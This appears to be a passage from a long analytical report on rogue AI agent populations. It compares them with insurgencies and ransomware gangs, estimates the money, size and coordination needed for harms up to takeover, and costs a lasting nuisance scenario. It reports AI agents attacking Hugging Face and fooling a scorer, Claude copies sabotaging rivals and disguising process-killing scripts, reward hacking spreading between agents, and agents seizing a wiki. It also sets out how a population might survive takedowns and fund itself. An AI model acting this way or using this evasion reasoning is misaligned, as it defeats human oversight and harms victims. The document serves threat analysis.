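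Insurgents can often hide and raise money in the same remote area. A rogue AI population would also need suitable hardware, and the states least able to enforce their laws have few AI chips. Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. The population would therefore have to hide mainly in strong states, on machines whose owners could switch off the AIs there as soon as they noticed them.

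Income is harder to compare. In the first case of the growth calculation, where each agent costs about $8,800 a year, the Islamic State's 2014 income would support around 216,000 agents. But agents cannot put up roadblocks or tax harvests. Their closest equivalent to a tax is repeated online extortion. Fraud victims are also more likely to complain than cocaine buyers, who want the product. However, an army could not take away an AI population's income by recapturing a city, as it could with the Islamic State's.

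The Islamic State also grew by conquest, which brought it more taxpayers and weapons. An AI population could similarly gain resources by hijacking computers. The worm that Guan and colleagues built gained processing power from some of the machines it entered. But such gains last only until the owner cleans the machine, whereas the Islamic State held Mosul for three years. An AI population could grow this way only if it captured useful machines faster than owners recovered them.

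A weak or distracted state was the most important condition in the cases of victory. Connable and Libicki found that governments that were democratic in name but not in practice won about 15% of their decided conflicts with insurgents. By contrast, Jones and Libicki counted 96 groups in rich countries whose terrorism had ended, and attributed 92 of those endings to policing or politics. AI agents would be freer than most insurgents to choose their opponent. They could run on computers in one country and rob people in another, so weak law enforcement anywhere might help them.

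Rogue AIs would benefit less than insurgents from a government's collapse. An Afghan soldier could surrender to the Taliban, whose fighters then patrolled the streets and ran the ministries. Nobody can surrender to hidden programs in the same way, and the programs would need human helpers to take over a police station. They might help disable a state but would struggle to rule what was left. They would also need the electricity and networks that often fail when a state collapses.

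Among the insurgencies with a clear winner that Connable and Libicki studied, insurgents with a state sponsor won twice as often as they lost, while those whose sponsor withdrew completely lost four times for every victory. This does not prove that sponsorship caused the victories, since states may prefer to back likely winners. A government could give an AI population money and protected hardware without controlling it, much as Pakistan supported the Taliban.

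Rebel groups depend most on public tolerance when they are new. Lewis argues that new rebels need silence from their neighbors more than food or money, because a few informers can destroy a small group. In Uganda, rebel groups were more likely to survive in ethnically uniform areas, where favorable rumors about them spread among relatives. Even the Lord's Resistance Army first tried to win people over with songs and friendly conversation.

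AI agents have no neighbors of this kind. The people most likely to notice them are network administrators, bank employees and staff at cloud companies, who have little reason to protect them but may not realize what they are seeing. Companies also sometimes keep quiet about break-ins to protect their reputations. Both problems would help an AI population stay hidden, but they are easier to overcome than family loyalty, for example by training staff and requiring companies to report attacks.

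### Where AI agents differ from human recruits

An AI population's biggest advantage over a human group is how fast it can grow. The Islamic State spent four years rebuilding, and its bombing campaign took about 13 months to double. In the first case of the growth calculation, an AI population doubles in nine days. A new copy starts with all the skills of the old one, doesn't have to be persuaded to join, and has no family to draw it away. If defenders had a year to respond to a human group, they might have only a week or two to respond to an AI population at the same stage.

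Police would also lose some of their best methods. They often defeat small groups by recruiting informers and arresting important members. Al-Qaeda in Iraq recovered even after losing four fifths of its top figures, and an AI population might have no irreplaceable leader. But copies of one model, unlike human members, share the same habits. If investigators capture one intact, they can question it thousands of times, study how it chooses its targets and look for the same behavior elsewhere. This could work even if the copies kept secrets from each other, as November 17's members could.

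A political ending, the most common kind in Jones and Libicki's data, might not be available with rogue AI. Governments can offer rebels an amnesty or seats in parliament, but it is unclear what they could offer rogue agents or how they would know that every copy had accepted. Of the 154 groups, out of 268, that ended in other ways, 69% ended through policing, 18% through victory and 13% through military force. These shares suggest that the 40% figure for policing understates how often it works against groups that will not negotiate. They are not forecasts for AI, because nobody knows what would have happened to the groups that chose politics if they had kept fighting.

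The number of attempts may matter more than any of these differences. Jones and Libicki's list averages only about 17 groups for each year it covers, partly because founding one means risking prison or death. Someone could start one rogue AI population after another with a downloaded model and a few rented computers. If each population had a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a serious threat, independent of the others, 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

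AI populations' chances of success would not be independent. Many populations would run the same few open-weight models, so a defense that stopped one could stop hundreds. If a new model made one population much better at earning money or hiding, hundreds of others could switch to it within days. Human groups cannot replace all their members with better ones that quickly. Human groups' low success rate is a good reason to expect any one AI population to fail, but a much weaker reason to expect all of them to fail.

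## How large, rich, capable and coordinated they would have to be

The danger from a rogue AI population depends on its size and, just as much, on how much money and hardware it has, how hard a task its agents can finish, and how well they work together. Similarly, nobody could have predicted the outcome in Mosul or Kabul from head counts alone, since the armies that collapsed far outnumbered their attackers.

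Karnofsky writes on his blog Cold Takes that what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". He can leave out capability and coordination because his argument assumes the AIs have both, but a population of rogue AIs on the internet might have neither.

Size, money, skill and coordination can only partly substitute for one another. Money can buy access to a better model until the provider closes the account. Large numbers can make up for low skill when failure is harmless, as when agents search their own copy of a program for flaws. They help much less when failures attract attention. Suppose each attempt to enter a guarded network has a 0.1% chance of success, and each failure has a 1% chance of alerting the defenders, who then block the way in. The chance of getting in before the alarm is at most about 9%, however many agents try. With a better model that succeeds in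 2% of attempts, that maximum rises to about 67%.

### Three human yardsticks

Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, had roughly 100 people on its payroll when an insider leaked its messages in 2022. In 2021, it took at least $180 million from victims. British and American authorities say that LockBit, a rival, rented its software to 194 criminal partners and collected about $500 million over roughly four years.

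North Korea's state hackers are a much larger force. South Korean officials put their number at 8,400 in 2024. IntelFusions' *North Korea's hacking machine is bigger than Lazarus* (2026) describes six specialized groups, some that spy and others that raise money. One group consists of fake IT workers who take salaried jobs abroad, send their wages home and share their access to company systems with North Korea.

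In late October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that companies and investigators froze about $3 billion within days. The thieves or their associates moved money through about 12,000 cryptocurrency wallets, switching to a new one every 25 seconds. An analyst thought they were using ordinary automation under human supervision, not an AI agent. From 2021 through 2026, suspected North Korean hacks took more than $13 billion.

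For comparison, the main American agency for civilian cyber defense, CISA, had about 3,300 employees and a budget of about $3 billion at the start of 2025. Much of that money paid for contractors and for tools that other agencies use.

### The yardsticks in agents and dollars

To convert these figures, assume that one agent does the work of one person. This leaves room for many mistakes and wasted hours, because an agent can run for about 8,760 hours a year, almost five times a person's working hours. Assume also that each agent runs GLM-5.2 and costs $29,000 a year, including replacing lost agents at the rates in the growth calculation. The last column shows how many agents each group could support if it spent all its money on computing.

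| Group | People | Money per year | Cost of one agent per person | Agents the money could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conti, 2021 | 100 | $180 million | $2.9 million | 6,200 |
| North Korea's hackers | 8,400 | $2.2 billion | $240 million | 76,000 |
| CISA, early 2025 | 3,300 | $3 billion | $96 million | 103,000 |

The North Korean income is an average over six years, and many of those hackers spy instead of stealing money.

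The result depends heavily on how much work each agent can do. If each agent could do the work of five people, 1,700 agents would match North Korea's workforce, at a cost of about $50 million a year. If it took ten agents to replace one person, the population would need 84,000 agents and $2.4 billion a year. It would have to steal slightly more than North Korea does in an average year just to pay for its computing.

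A rogue population could therefore match a ransomware gang's head count cheaply, but matching its income would be much harder. Conti took in $1.8 million per employee, whereas agents have yet to show they can cover their own costs. AI labor isn't especially cheap by criminal standards either, since Conti paid many of its programmers only up to about $24,000 a year.

One successful theft could suddenly make a population much richer. The Binance money that investigators did not freeze would pay for about 114,000 GLM-5.2 agents for a year, not counting the launderers' share. An expert Greig quotes says TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers, who then bear the risk of the funds being frozen. Such launderers might also buy stolen funds from rogue agents, but they might just as easily cheat a seller that has no state behind it.

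A rogue AI population that matched North Korea's hacking operation would still fall well short of causing a disaster on the scale used here. North Korea has thousands of trained people, a refuge that foreign police cannot enter and years of practice, yet its cryptocurrency thefts total a small fraction of $100 billion. This is only partly reassuring, because its government wants money and has reasons to fear retaliation, so it may have done less damage than it could.

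Other harms call for different combinations. The entries below are guesses at rough scale, based on the obstacles to each kind of attack.

| Harm | Agents | Money | Ability | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime on North Korea's scale | Thousands | Little to start with | Skilled hacking and fraud | Small separate groups |
| National blackout lasting weeks | Hundreds or thousands | Millions of dollars | New attacks on industrial systems | Secrecy and exact timing |
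| Contagious weapon | Dozens | Millions of dollars | Expert biology | A small group with loyal human helpers |
| Takeover | Millions, or control of other people's AIs | As much as a large state | Better than people at most work | Nearly all agents |

The number of agents needed to cause a catastrophe depends on what they are trying to do. A million agents committing fraud could be less dangerous than a few dozen with expert knowledge of biology and the help of a willing laboratory worker.

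### Sharp and gradual thresholds

Some harms grow roughly in proportion to the population. If 1,000 agents steal $10 million a month, 2,000 might steal nearly twice as much, and there is no obvious point at which the losses become intolerable. At a sharp threshold, a small improvement instead leads to a very different outcome.

The clearest sharp threshold is the income at which a population can pay for its own growth, which is $24 a day per agent in the first case of the growth calculation. If 100 agents each earned $23 a day, about 16 would be left after a year, while at $25 a day there would be about 620. Both figures assume that income per agent stays constant because the population is small. A population with savings could survive below the threshold for a while, so a large theft might keep it going until a better model raised its earnings.

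Another possible threshold is the size at which a population could survive a coordinated takedown. Suppose police and cloud companies in many countries act on the same day and have a 1% chance of missing any one hiding place. A population in ten places has about a 10% chance of keeping at least one. With 100 places the chance is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. The hiding places have to be independent, so 50,000 agents renting from one cloud company count as having only one. If every copy hides in the same way, a single method of detection might find them all.

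Police seizures can weaken a group even if it survives them. Police from ten countries seized LockBit's servers in February 2024, and the gang had a new site running within a week. But by May it had only 69 active partners, down from 194. People had reason to stop trusting a gang whose records the police had read. AI copies might be less wary, but they too would lose the use of any accounts and passwords in seized records.

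The ability to find new software flaws would let a population attack even organizations that install every fix. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some idea of how suddenly this ability might arrive. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source programs, and another agent judged whether each flaw was real and new. Agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266, while those running the weaker Opus 4.8 found 41. The increase is steep, but it isn't a sharp threshold, because the weaker model could already find new flaws. A threshold might still exist for a particular well-protected target.

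Karnofsky suggests that a population might also acquire enough weapons and human allies that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. It could then grow openly, because finding it would no longer be enough to stop it.

Crossing one threshold could help a population cross another. For example, a population that learned to find new security flaws could steal more machines, which would lower its costs and might let it grow on an income that had been too small before.

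### Cooperation on a shared problem

Coordination matters little for petty crime. A million agents split into 10,000 rival bands could commit a great deal of fraud, but they would find it much harder to keep a country's power off for weeks. One band might demand a ransom from a power company, alerting its engineers while another band was still hiding in the company's network.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were all trying to fool the scorer, and together they reached several goals that Wijk and colleagues think even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. They invented rules for shared equipment, such as posting "HOLD" to reserve it or "VETO" to stop a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign messages cryptographically. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the main organizer.

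The rules did not always work. One agent announced a risky plan and said it would go ahead unless someone objected, then waited only about 40 seconds. Others ignored holds or overwrote shared files.

The agents that risked their own chances for the group often had little of their computing budget left or believed they had already failed. An agent that gave up a machine it needed in order to keep running would lose more. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of their behavior. A rogue population running a different model might cooperate less.

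A small rogue group could use other agents that don't share its aim or even know what they are helping with. In the hacking campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, spies had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking pieces and give them to other copies of Claude, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*.

### Copies with conflicting goals

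Anthropic's August 2026 conflict experiment is the best evidence that copies of one model don't automatically form a team. Three copies of Claude each had to translate the same program into a different language, so at most one could succeed. Anthropic based the setup on behavior it had seen in real use and ran the test 120 times for each model.

Every model tested engaged in sabotage. One copy of Opus 4.6 planned to disguise its program as a rival's so that the rival's software would leave it alone. A copy of Opus 4.8 made a script for killing other agents' processes look like a health monitor. In most runs with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, the conflict either ended when one copy locked the others out or did not end at all, but 98% of runs with the more capable Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

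That result gives less reason to hope that infighting would keep rogue populations weak, since the populations of 2027 may run models as capable as Mythos 5. But greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 sometimes locked their rivals out before making peace. In many truces, the agents also asked a human to settle the matter, and a rogue population would have no human in charge to ask.

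In several runs, Mythos 5 copies found a solution without a human by holding a contest to see which version of the program ran fastest. The losers gave up only their original instructions. Copies competing for the last available processors would have more to lose, and so more reason to cheat or reject the result.

### How a habit spreads

A population could also become more uniform without leaders or agreements, if agents copied what worked for others. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating spreads this way, in 17 experiments involving 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they could not complete.

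In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated.

To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three more rounds. Agents that had at least one cheater among their six neighbors cheated 44% of the time, while the rest did so only 2% of the time.

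A useful method of theft might spread through a rogue population in the same way, and so might a careless habit that helps defenders find the population. But copying a cheat is much easier than carrying out a joint plan, because each agent benefits without relying on anyone else. The cheating was also fragile. When the networks moved to a new problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In smaller teams, two warnings from honest agents cut the number of cheaters from 61 in 80 to 2 in 80, if nobody had marked the cheat as accepted.

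The results may not hold for every model. About 80% of the agents ran the same OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. The tasks were all short programming problems, so they provide little evidence about whether agents would copy something riskier, such as attacking a hospital.

### Agents with no common task

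Similar agents can get in each other's way even when they are not enemies. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity sent 2.4 million job requests to the system, which accepted 117. In another, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate versions of a project the same name. Rogue copies that all chose the same cheap cloud company or the same victim would quickly use up the opportunity and become easier to notice.

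Rogue AIs might also fail to use information that only one of them has. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as job candidates. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, while facts that individual agents alone knew favored the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models did so 17 to 36% of the time. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly. So if only one copy in a rogue population noticed investigators closing in, the others might ignore that copy.

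Selfish agents can cooperate when each one gains. In a simulated market, Anthropic told between three and eight agents to maximize their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round, and without one they matched each other's prices to the penny. Rogue agents might divide up victims or share stolen passwords in the same way, without any common purpose. But a seller gives up nothing by agreeing on prices, while a large attack would require some agents to take risks for the benefit of others.

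None of these experiments made an agent's survival depend on beating the others, and the longest lasted only hours. A more realistic test would give hundreds of agents separate budgets that could run out, too few processors for all of them, and several weeks to fight or reach agreements.

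## What a lasting nuisance would cost

If the nuisance view is right, rogue agents will never learn to cooperate on a large attack and will stay too poor and weak to do anything worse than steal, but they could keep stealing for decades. Victims would lose money and computing time, and organizations would spend more on defense. People would trust online messages and identities less, and everyone would give up some freedom so that governments could keep the number of rogue agents down. Researchers have roughly estimated the financial cost of the victims' losses and the extra defense, but have made few such estimates for the lost trust and freedom.

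### What victims lose now

People and companies told the FBI they lost $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That was 26% more than in 2024 and about five times as much as in 2020. Fake investments accounted for $8.6 billion, business email compromise for $3 billion and fake technical support for $2.1 billion. AI agents could do much of the work in these scams, which is mostly writing persuasive messages and answering the replies.

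The FBI's count includes only what victims report, and its ransomware figures usually leave out lost business, wages and repairs. Reported ransomware losses were therefore only $32 million, less than a fifth of what the Conti gang took worldwide in 2021. The FBI also has no category for stolen computing. In the first case of the growth calculation, 67,000 agents use about $490 million of computing a year, so even if they stole all of it, the owners would lose much less than fraud victims already do. The Consumer Federation of America, which tries to allow for unreported crime, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion in 2025, about seven times the FBI's figure, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026).

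Worldwide estimates vary far more. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviewed 27 of them, ranging from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Some cover only the money that criminals receive, while others add repairs, defense or stolen trade secrets. Security companies also have a commercial reason to publish large numbers. The highest estimate, $22.5 trillion, or about 22% of the world's output, comes from a 2018 RAND model that applied the losses in about 900 recorded incidents to whole industries. Another RAND model treated everything a company owns as exposed to attack, and RAND acknowledged that this included cornfields. Such models estimate what attackers could destroy in theory.

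Lukosiute and colleagues estimated worldwide losses from crime by scaling the FBI's 2024 total up to the size of the world economy. The estimate is about $70 billion if victims report 90% of their losses and about $630 billion if they report 10%, so the assumed reporting rate alone can change it ninefold.

Their own best estimate is $500 billion a year: $200 billion that individuals lose, $200 billion that organizations lose or spend on repairs, and $100 billion for defense. They are 90% confident that the true figure lies between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The figure for organizations extrapolates from a survey of 2,180 British businesses. The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey that asked about 10,000 American adults about six kinds of crime, and it assumes that those six make up 30% of all cybercrime against individuals. The same report gives the six crimes' share in 2024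 as 14%, which would raise the estimate of individuals' losses to about $440 billion. The $500 billion is therefore little more than a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude.

### Defense and cleanup

Preventing an online crime can cost far more than criminals earn from it. *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a botnet that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010. Its owners earned about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent more than $1 billion on spam prevention. Even a third of that spending would be over 120 times what the owners earned.

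Anderson and colleagues recommended spending less on antivirus software and firewalls and more on catching criminals, because a small number of gangs commit many of the crimes. A follow-up study, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), gave the same advice. That advice would be much harder to follow with rogue AI, because nobody can put an agent in jail. Police could still arrest the people who launder its money or knowingly rent it computers, but more of the money would go to prevention, which is an inefficient way to spend it.

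The Conficker worm shows how slow cleanup can be even when nobody resists it. The worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed. In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers took over or blocked most of the web addresses that the worm's makers used to send it orders. The makers regained control of part of the botnet for a while and used it to sell fake antivirus software to almost a million people, but they later abandoned it.

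Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, counted the machines that kept trying to contact those addresses. Nearly a million still carried the worm six years after its makers lost control. In the median country the number fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Germany, Japan and several other countries had national programs to help people clean their computers, with no visible effect on the worm. Some internet providers may have ignored it because it no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers that did warn customers said that some took no notice and others were soon reinfected.

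A fall of 37% a year is about 0.13% a day. In the first case of the growth calculation, defenders remove 2% of rogue agents a day, roughly 15 times as fast. Agents on neglected home computers might therefore last much longer than that calculation assumes. But few of the machines that carried Conficker could have run a useful AI model, and a busy graphics processor is easier to notice.

Neglected machines also attract other intruders. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the internet addresses in a later botnet, GameoverZeus, also appeared in Conficker's records, or 6% when they compared the two sets of records day by day. A rogue population could hide on such machines or launch attacks from them for years, even if the model itself ran elsewhere.

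### Trust and privacy

Anderson and colleagues count lost trust as an indirect cost of cybercrime. Their examples include banks that keep more branch staff because customers are afraid to bank online, and citizens who avoid electronic public services. Lukosiute and colleagues leave such costs out of their total because they are hard to measure, but think the costs they left out may well exceed the ones they counted.

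People might become more suspicious as fraud grows. Losses reported to the FBI from criminals posing as government officials rose from $406 million in 2024 to $798 million in 2025. In another type of fraud, an older person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email that seemed to come from the title company handling the sale, with instructions to send more than $1.3 million to a criminal's account. A buyer who hears of such cases will want to check every payment instruction, including genuine ones, by some other means.

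If people trusted messages less, the time they spent checking them could cost more than theft. If each of the 267 million adults in the United States spent one extra minute a day making sure that messages were genuine, that would take about 1.6 billion hours a year. At $20 an hour, that time would be worth $32 billion, more than all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. The minute and the hourly value are only illustrative.

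The loss of freedom would come mainly from measures against the agents. Identity checks on everyone who rents a computer would make new copies more expensive, but they would also stop journalists and dissidents from renting anonymously and shut out people without documents that a foreign company accepts. Agents that hijack computers would avoid the checks.

Checks would also flag innocent customers. Suppose cloud companies screen 10 million customers, of whom 1,000 are rogue agents. A test that catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 900 agents and about 100,000 innocent customers. More than 99% of the customers refused service or asked to prove their identity again would be innocent. The companies would also have to store millions of identity documents, which thieves could steal. In 2025, victims reported $1.3 billion in losses from personal data breaches.

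A government can lift emergency controls once the emergency is over. If rogue agents remained a nuisance for decades, it would be hard to say when the controls should end, and officials could use the records collected under them to find critics or migrants. A society might reasonably decide to put up with more theft by rogue agents in exchange for fewer controls.

### A worked estimate

If cybercrime costs $500 billion a year and rogue agents add 4.3%, they would add $21.5 billion a year, or $215 billion over ten years. If the underlying cost of cybercrime rose by 10% a year, the ten-year figure would be about $340 billion.

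The 4.3% is the share of losses reported to the FBI for 2025 that came from complaints involving AI ($893 million of $20.9 billion). People committed those crimes, so the estimate assumes that rogue agents would one day add as much in losses as all the AI-assisted crime that victims noticed in 2025. Victims often can't tell whether a criminal used AI, and nobody has measured what rogue agents would steal, so this is a convenient benchmark rather than a forecast.

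A 4.3% increase is probably a high benchmark for a population that stays weak. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate that criminals take roughly $275 billion a year directly from individuals and organizations. To add 4.3% to that, rogue agents would have to steal about $12 billion a year, more than five times what North Korea's hackers steal in an average year. The 67,000 agents in the first case of the growth calculation spend about $590 million a year. If they stole all of it, they would add about 0.2% to what criminals take.

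| Added to the cost of cybercrime | What the percentage rests on | Cost per year | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 67,000 agents that live entirely by theft | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| 4.3% | Share of AI-related losses in the FBI's 2025 count | $21.5 billion | $215 billion |
| 20% | No measurement; the increase needed to add $100 billion a year | $100 billion | $1 trillion |

The ten-year costs assume that cybercrime stays at today's level. Uncertainty about that level matters as much as uncertainty about the percentage. If cybercrime costs $100 billion a year, 4.3% of that is $4.3 billion, but if it costs $1 trillion, the figure is $43 billion.

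The estimate also assumes that defense spending rises in proportion to losses, but the spam example suggests it could rise much faster. If fear of rogue agents led organizations to spend 20% more on defense while other costs rose by 4.3%, the yearly total would be about $37 billion.

Supporters of the nuisance view can fairly call $21.5 billion a year bearable, since it is about 0.02% of the world's output, or less than $3 per person. Over ten years, the total would pass the financial threshold for a disaster on the scale used here, but the cost in any single year would be far below it.

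People might not notice the increase. The losses reported to the FBI grew by 26% in one year without any known rogue population, so a further 4.3% would be easy to miss. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that existing data are too incomplete to show gradual increases caused by AI. Voters and insurers can't easily respond to losses that nobody can trace to their source. This weakens one argument for the nuisance view, that efforts to contain rogue agents would grow with the damage.

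### Who would pay

The cost would average $3 a person but be very unevenly spread. In the FBI's data for 2025, people aged 60 and over lost $7.7 billion, or about $38,000 per complaint, nearly twice the average for all complaints. Small firms are exposed too, because they can't spread the cost of a security team over millions of customers as a large bank can. More than 1,400 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints came from businesses such as law firms, electricians and land surveyors, which are outside the sectors that the government considers critical.

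Liability rules also affect who pays. Anderson and colleagues suspected that British banks' reported losses from card fraud fell after 2008 partly because banks were pushing more of the losses onto shops and cardholders. If banks refused to compensate customers fooled by a rogue agent, they would have less reason to stop the fraud.

Poorer countries would probably suffer more than their share. After adjusting for software piracy, Asghari and colleagues found that countries with little digital development had about 2.2 times as many infections per user of vulnerable Windows versions as digitally advanced countries at the peak of the Conficker worm. Countries where unlicensed software was common had about 5.5 times as many as those where it was rare. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. Twelve years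 after the worm appeared, the security company Bitdefender still recorded up to 150,000 detections a month, mostly in Brazil, India, Thailand and the Philippines, according to *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*.

Better AI defenses may widen the gap. Lukosiute and colleagues note that large companies and rich countries account for most of the world's security spending, so small firms, health services and poorer countries may benefit less. As the best-protected targets became harder to rob, rogue agents would have more reason to turn to the others. This would barely show in world totals, because a $500 theft adds the same amount whether the victim earns that much in a day or in three months.

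### What an average hides

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the outage cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, based its loss model on past failures and its monitoring of about 6,000 technology businesses. The estimate leaves out knock-on losses at other companies.

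The CrowdStrike outage disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500. The six airlines among them lost about $860 million, while 130 manufacturers together lost only $36 million, according to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024). Insurance was likely to cover no more than 10 to 20% of the $5.4 billion total. Ordinary cybercrime costs the world about that much every four days, but its losses are spread over millions of victims rather than falling on about 125 companies at once.

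Nobody was trying to prolong the CrowdStrike outage. Rogue agents might deliberately disable a widely used program and interfere with repairs, or they might do both by mistake while competing for machines. A rogue population could therefore do little harm in most years, and be manageable on average, but still cause a very bad year.

The best reply is that rare events have so far been a small part of the cost of cybercrime. Lukosiute and colleagues cite a high estimate of $10 billion for WannaCry, which is 2% of their total for cybercrime's yearly cost. It would take 19 outages as costly as CrowdStrike's in one year to cause more than $100 billion in losses. Many software companies also escaped the worst of that outage because they run their cloud services on Linux.

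That record is reassuring about accidents and simple worms, but it includes no year in which a rogue AI population was active. Suppose such a population cost $21.5 billion in an ordinary year and also had a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The rare loss would add $20 billion to the average yearly cost, nearly doubling it. Yet any given decade would have an 82% chance of passing without such a loss, and after ten such years most people would probably think the population cost only $21.5 billion a year.

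## How people would respond to an outbreak

The nuisance view relies on defenses that grow with the damage, and one hope within the complication view is that an outbreak would serve as a warning shot. Both depend on how people react to a harmful event they survive. A rogue population that did something shocking in its first month might frighten people into acting, while one that did little harm for ten years would give them time to get used to it.

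The alarm prediction is that an outbreak would push governments and companies to adopt measures they would otherwise put off for years. The habituation prediction is that people would come to see rogue agents as a routine nuisance of using the internet and would not act on the warning.

### What makes an event change policy

Political scientists call an event that suddenly moves a problem up the political agenda a focusing event. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) describes these events as sudden and fairly rare, with harm concentrated on one place or group, and known to officials and the public at about the same time. An event can also qualify if it reveals that greater harm is possible later, as a warning shot does. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why alarm alone often does not lead officials to act. They pay attention to a problem for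 a limited time, and they usually act only if someone has already worked out a solution and politicians see an advantage in adopting it.

A rogue AI population would be most likely to change policy if people could see who was responsible, it hurt someone powerful, and a policy was already written. A visible culprit gives prosecutors someone to charge and legislators someone to question. Harm to a large bank affects people who can get the rules changed, whereas a retired person who loses $38,000 to fraud usually can't. Having a policy ready saves the months it would take to write one, during which attention may move elsewhere.

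People are more likely to get used to rogue AI attacks if losses build up slowly, if they disagree about who is to blame, and if the attacks are frequent but small. After an attack by agents running an open-weight model, people could blame whoever started the agents, the company that published the weights, or the victim's poor security. People who get through frequent small attacks also learn that they can cope with them, but that is little evidence that they could cope with a larger one.

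A simple model shows how much the speed of onset could matter. Suppose that people react only to losses they did not expect, and that each month they move their expectation a tenth of the way toward what actually happened. If losses grow by a fraction g every month, the unexpected part eventually settles at this share of the total:

g / (g + 0.1)

| Time for losses to double | Monthly growth | Share of losses that people did not expect |
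|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2% | 17% |
| 1 year | 6% | 38% |
| 3 months | 26% | 72% |
| 9 days | about 900% | 99% |

The one tenth is a guess, but a slower or faster adjustment would produce the same pattern. If losses doubled every three years, five sixths of the damage would already seem normal. If they doubled every nine days, like the population in the first case of the growth calculation, almost all of the damage would come as a shock. A fast-growing population should therefore alarm people more than a slow-growing one, if it does more harm as it grows.

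### An oil spill and a run of data breaches

The wreck of the oil tanker Exxon Valdez, one of the cases Birkland studied, met most of the conditions for alarm. On March 24, 1989, the ship ran aground off Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The public knew which company was responsible, and television showed the dying seabirds. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for more than a decade, so it had already done much of the work on a law. In August 1990, 17 months after the spill, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which both houses had passed in its final form with no votes against it. The act made companies liable for more of the damage from their spills and required new tankers to have double hulls.

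Thefts of personal data in the United States led to much less. Hackers took the details of about 40 million payment cards from the retailer Target in 2013, the records of more than 21 million people from the government's personnel office in 2015, and data on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017. Congress held hearings but did not pass a general law on data security in the years that followed. People divided the blame between distant thieves and careless companies, and most victims lost little that they could trace to any one theft. By 2018 every state required companies to tell people when thieves had taken their data, and these notices became routine.

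Two cases cannot prove a theory, especially when they were chosen for their outcomes. But most of what a weak rogue population would do looks more like data theft than an oil spill.

### From the attack to the calls for a slowdown

The public learned about the Hugging Face attack late and in pieces. Forlini (2026) gives the sequence in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on July 19. Staff found evidence on July 20 that their own agents were responsible, and OpenAI said so publicly the next day. It revealed the agents' message board at a security conference on August 5. The detailed reports by OpenAI and by METR and Redwood Research came out on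 August 26, six weeks after the attack.

Another warning took longer to reach the public. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) reports that OpenAI seems to have known for months before anyone announced it that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki. An AI company can often keep such an incident to itself, unlike an oil company with a large spill, so officials and the public may learn of a warning only when the company chooses to disclose it or a victim speaks up.

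OpenAI was also among the first to act. In early August it said it would slow development of its newest model, Astra, because of cybersecurity concerns. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From September 20 to October 1 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access.

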